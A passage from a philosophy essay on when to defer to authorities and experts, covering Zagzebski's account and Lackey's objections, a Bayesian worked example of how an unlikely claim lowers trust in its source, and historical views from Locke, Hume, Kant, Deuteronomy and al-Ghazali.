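Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which subjects guess whether a light will flash red or green. If it flashes green 75% of the time, rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time if they can't predict the order.

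One of Lackey's objections is that Zagzebski's test is too easy to pass. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may reflect as carefully as she can and still conclude that her group's leaders are the best guide, because the group also shaped the beliefs she reflects with. The more closed a group is, the more likely its members are to still accept its teachings after reflecting on them.

Another objection concerns outrageous claims. Suppose a woman regards her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces everything she knows on the subject, it becomes rational for her to believe him. Zagzebski replies that an outrageous claim can show that someone isn't an authority. A patient whose doctor tells her to take 4,000 pills an hour should trust her own judgment about the pills more than her judgment about the doctor. But Lackey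 asks how the claim can seem outrageous if the patient has already set aside everything she knows about pills. To notice that it's absurd, she has to weigh it against her own evidence, which Zagzebski says she shouldn't do.

Lackey also thinks Raz's argument fails on its own terms. A judge who gave the authority's word enough weight to always outweigh her own reasons would be right as often as one who let it replace them. A judge could do better than both by following the authority except when she is certain, or knows, that it's wrong.

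The first point is right, but the second is less useful than it looks. In the example above, the judge is right in only seven of the 34 disagreements. If she could pick out those seven, she would be right 97% of the time. But if she feels certain in ten of the disagreements, overruling the authority in those ten helps only if she's right in more than five of them. She would have to be right much more often when she feels certain than she is across all the disagreements. Resolving to overrule the authority only when she knows it's wrong doesn't solve this, because people who are mistaken often think they know.

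Lackey also points out that if the authority turns out to be a fraud, a judge who believed whatever it said has nothing to fall back on, because she had no reason to collect evidence or listen to its opponents. This is a good reason to keep records and go on hearing other views, but she can do both while deferring to the authority.

Lackey would treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is evidence to weigh with the rest. Jurors do this when they hear expert witnesses from both sides. If experts were authorities, she says, jurors would have little to do. A good adviser also explains herself, listens and answers questions, as an ethics consultant in a hospital must do with frightened families. Lackey thinks this makes experts easier to identify when they disagree, because even a layperson who doesn't know which of them is right can tell who explains the issue more clearly.

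This seems to be the weakest part of her view. Clear explanations are valuable, but Goldman's warning about polished speakers applies here too. A judge who chooses advisers by how well they explain will find good explainers, who help her understand the question but may still lead her to the wrong answer.

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defended a revised version of Zagzebski's view in 2020. In their version, an authority's belief defeats the judge's own reasons, much as learning that she has been making arithmetic mistakes all day should stop her relying on a sum she has just done. This explains how a judge can stop relying on her reasons about a question while still using her evidence about the authority, and they argue that it doesn't require blind trust. But those reasons and that evidence are hard to separate in the case of the pastor, since what the woman knows about women is also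 her best evidence that he's unreliable.

Much of this dispute depends on whether the source already has the judge's evidence. If it does, and weighs that evidence better than she can, she would count the same reasons twice by adding them to its verdict. If it lacks something she knows, Elga's rule takes that into account. Neither case requires her to set her reasons aside permanently, so Zagzebski seems to go further than necessary.

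Her account is also hard to apply to AI models, because it refers to what the authority believes, and it's debatable whether a model believes anything. Even if it does, the confidence expressed in its text may differ from the probabilities it computes, as Steyvers and colleagues found, and the judge would have to decide which of these is its belief. Dorst and colleagues avoid this problem because they don't require an expert to have beliefs. They count a person's own evidence and the objective chances as experts. On their account, a judge only needs to ask whether she would rather make decisions with the model's numbers than with her own.

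### The cost of one unlikely assertion

Elga's eggplants and Zagzebski's pills are both cases in which a claim counts against the source that makes it. Bayes' rule shows how much.

Suppose the judge thinks a claim A has a 1% chance of being true. She gives a source a 10% chance of being omniscient and honest. Otherwise, she expects it to be right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, whether the answer is yes or no. The source then says that A is true. In 10,000 situations like this one, she should expect the following:

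| | Situations | Times the source asserts A |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient, A true | 10 | 10 |
| Omniscient, A false | 990 | 0 |
| Not omniscient, A true | 90 | 81 |
| Not omniscient, A false | 8,910 | 891 |

The source asserts A in 982 of these situations. A is true in 91 of them, so her belief in A should rise from 1% to about 9%. The source is omniscient in 10 of the 982, so her belief in its omniscience should fall from 10% to about 1%.

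The source loses the same amount of credit if A is true, because the judge doesn't know that it is. When she can check the answers, by contrast, each correct one helps the source a little. If she later found out that A was true, she would raise her estimate of the chance that the source is omniscient to 11%, slightly higher than her starting estimate.

Starting with much more trust helps less than one might expect. If the judge were 90% sure beforehand that the source was omniscient, its assertion would raise her belief in A only to 50% and lower her belief in its omniscience to 45%. A judge who was completely certain of the source would believe A outright, but she would also believe the claim about the eggplants.

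The result depends heavily on how many possible answers the question has. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Suppose instead that a question has 100 possible answers, that the judge considers them equally likely, and that a mistaken source is equally likely to give any of the wrong ones. Each answer again has a 1% chance of being right. But when the source names one, her belief in that answer should rise to 91%, while her belief in the source's omniscience stays at 10%. Her belief in the answer rises so much because a mistaken source would have been unlikely to give that particular one. For the same reason, people don't doubt a newspaper's report of a winning lottery number, however long the odds against that number were.

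So a claim is incredible only if it has a low prior probability and is the sort of thing that a mistaken or dishonest source would be likely to say.

### When the judge is the one who is wrong

In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke tells a story about a Dutch ambassador who described his country to the king of Siam. The ambassador said that in cold weather the water sometimes became so hard that people could walk on it, and that it would bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the ambassador's strange stories until then, because he seemed a sober and honest man, but now he was sure the ambassador was lying.

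The king's reasoning was sound, given what he knew. He had never seen ice, and travellers do make things up. But he ended up with a worse opinion of an excellent source because it had told him something true.

This can happen repeatedly. Suppose the judge in the example follows Bayes' rule but has been badly taught, and an omniscient source tells her three unrelated truths, each of which she gives a 1% chance. Each one divides her odds that the source is omniscient by 10.8, so after the third she gives it a chance of about 1 in 11,000. If a flatterer tells her three things she is already 99% sure of, her belief that he is omniscient rises from 10% to about 13%, so she ends up trusting him more than the omniscient source.

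People do judge sources in this way. In experiments that Peter Collins, Ulrike Hahn and colleagues published in 2018, people thought a source less reliable after it made an unexpected claim, and a less reliable source had less influence on what they believed. The researchers connected this to political polarisation. Two people who begin with different opinions can hear the same speaker and come to disagree about whether he's reliable. They will then respond differently to whatever he says next, even on other subjects.

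Hahn also worked with Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow on computer simulations of otherwise ideal reasoners who didn't know how good their evidence was. The team compared two kinds of reasoner, those who judged a source by how well its reports fitted their expectations and those who could learn from outcomes. They found that misjudging a source did little harm under some conditions, but that no strategy helped under others.

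Elga gives a reason to be suspicious of this kind of reasoning when the other party seemed an equally good judge beforehand. Suppose two friends think they are equally good at judging some kind of question, then disagree about a hundred of them. The disagreements alone don't show who made the mistakes, so it would be absurd for one friend to assume that she was right in most of these cases and conclude that she was the better judge.

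The judge can apply this to herself by checking how often she is wrong when she feels sure. Suppose claims of this kind that she gave a 1% chance turned out to be true 20% of the time. She should then start with 20% for A instead of 1%. With the other figures unchanged, the source's assertion raises her belief in A to 72%, and the chance that the source is omniscient falls only to about 8%. The king could also have checked the claim about the ice, for example by sending someone to the Netherlands in winter.

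### Older rules for prophets

Religious writers faced the problem of incredible claims long before Bayes' rule, because a prophet claims to speak for a source that can't be wrong, and his listeners have to decide whether he does.

The Book of Deuteronomy has two tests for prophets. In chapter 18, if a prophet speaks in God's name and his prediction fails, God didn't send the message. In chapter 13, if a prophet announces a sign that comes true and then urges people to follow other gods, they must not listen to him, because God is testing them.

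Under the two chapters, a failed prediction shows that a prophet is false, but a successful one doesn't prove he is genuine. If God allows false prophets to work wonders as a test, as in chapter 13, a wonder is poor evidence that a prophet is genuine. The test in chapter 18 is much like checking a forecast, and has the same disadvantage for someone who must act before the outcome is known. Croesus could have applied it only after losing his war. Jonah is a hard case for this test, because he announced that Nineveh would fall in forty days, but God spared the city when its people repented. If a prediction can carry an unspoken condition, a single failure is weaker evidence against a prophet than it seems.

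The Persian theologian al-Ghazali considered a more extreme case in *Deliverance from Error*, around the beginning of the twelfth century. He knows that ten is more than three. Suppose a man tells him that three is more than ten and offers to prove it by turning a stick into a snake. Al-Ghazali wrote that even if he saw the man do it, he would not doubt that ten is more than three, but would only wonder how the man had done it.

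If the judge gives a claim a probability of zero, no assertion or miracle can raise it, and making the claim can only lower the judge's trust in the source. Al-Ghazali's example works even if the probability is above zero, because turning sticks into snakes has no obvious connection with being right about numbers.

Later in the same book, al-Ghazali explains how people can recognise a real prophet. Someone who has studied medicine can tell from Galen's books that he was a doctor, and someone who understands prophecy can recognise a prophet from his teachings and their effects on those who follow them. Al-Ghazali thought this was much better evidence than a stick turning into a snake, which on its own could be magic. But this method brings back Plato's problem, because the believer needs some understanding of prophecy before he can recognise a prophet.

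### Locke, Hume and Kant

In book IV, chapter xviii of the *Essay*, Locke argues that we should defer fully to God, because whatever God has revealed is certainly true, but that reason must judge whether God has revealed it. He concludes that nobody should accept a supposed revelation that contradicts something they clearly know, such as that one body can't be in two distant places at once. They can never be as sure that the revelation came from God as they are that it's false.

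Locke thinks that a clear revelation should override merely probable opinions. But in the calculation above, the judge's 99% confidence that A was false, though only a probable opinion, was also evidence that the source wasn't omniscient. She would need independent evidence of where the message came from, strong enough to offset the doubt that the message itself had raised about the source.

In his 1748 essay on miracles, David Hume argued that testimony is enough evidence for a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. The ordinary source in the example is wrong one time in ten, so its word can't establish a claim that starts with a 1% chance of being true. It would have to be right 99% of the time to raise the judge's confidence even to 50%. Hume thought the prior probability of a miracle was far lower than 1%, because miracles go against all experience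 of how nature works.

Richard Price, who edited and published Bayes' work after Bayes died, objected to Hume that people often rightly believe reports of very improbable things, such as lottery results. He was right that improbability alone isn't enough reason to reject a report. But a careless newspaper might have printed any of thousands of lottery numbers, whereas religious witnesses who are mistaken or lying have special reasons to report a miracle. Hume had stressed that people enjoy tales of wonder and that believers may lie for what they think is a good cause. So the lottery example shows that Hume's rule needs to be stated more carefully, but it gives little support to any particular miracle.

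Immanuel Kant wrote in *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798) that if God really spoke to someone, that person could never know it was God, because human senses can't recognise an infinite being. But he thought the person could sometimes know that it wasn't God, because a voice that commands something immoral can't be God's, however majestic it seems.

Kant's example was Abraham, who heard a voice telling him to sacrifice his son. Kant thought Abraham should have answered that he was certain he ought not to kill his son, but wasn't certain that the voice was God's. This is the same argument as Zagzebski's reply about the pills, except that the certainty is moral rather than medical. It's also a stricter version of the test in Deuteronomy 13, because the content of a message can rule out the speaker but nothing can confirm him.

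A believer can object that an omniscient God might have reasons that Abraham couldn't imagine. That would be a good answer if Abraham knew God was speaking, since he would then have no information that the speaker lacked. But he didn't know that, and the same objection could be used to defend any voice that claims to be God. Kant's rule is only as good as the judge's moral certainties, and the king of Siam was certain too. But the king's mistake did him little harm and he could have corrected it by seeing some ice, whereas Abraham could not have brought his son back if he was wrong about the voice.
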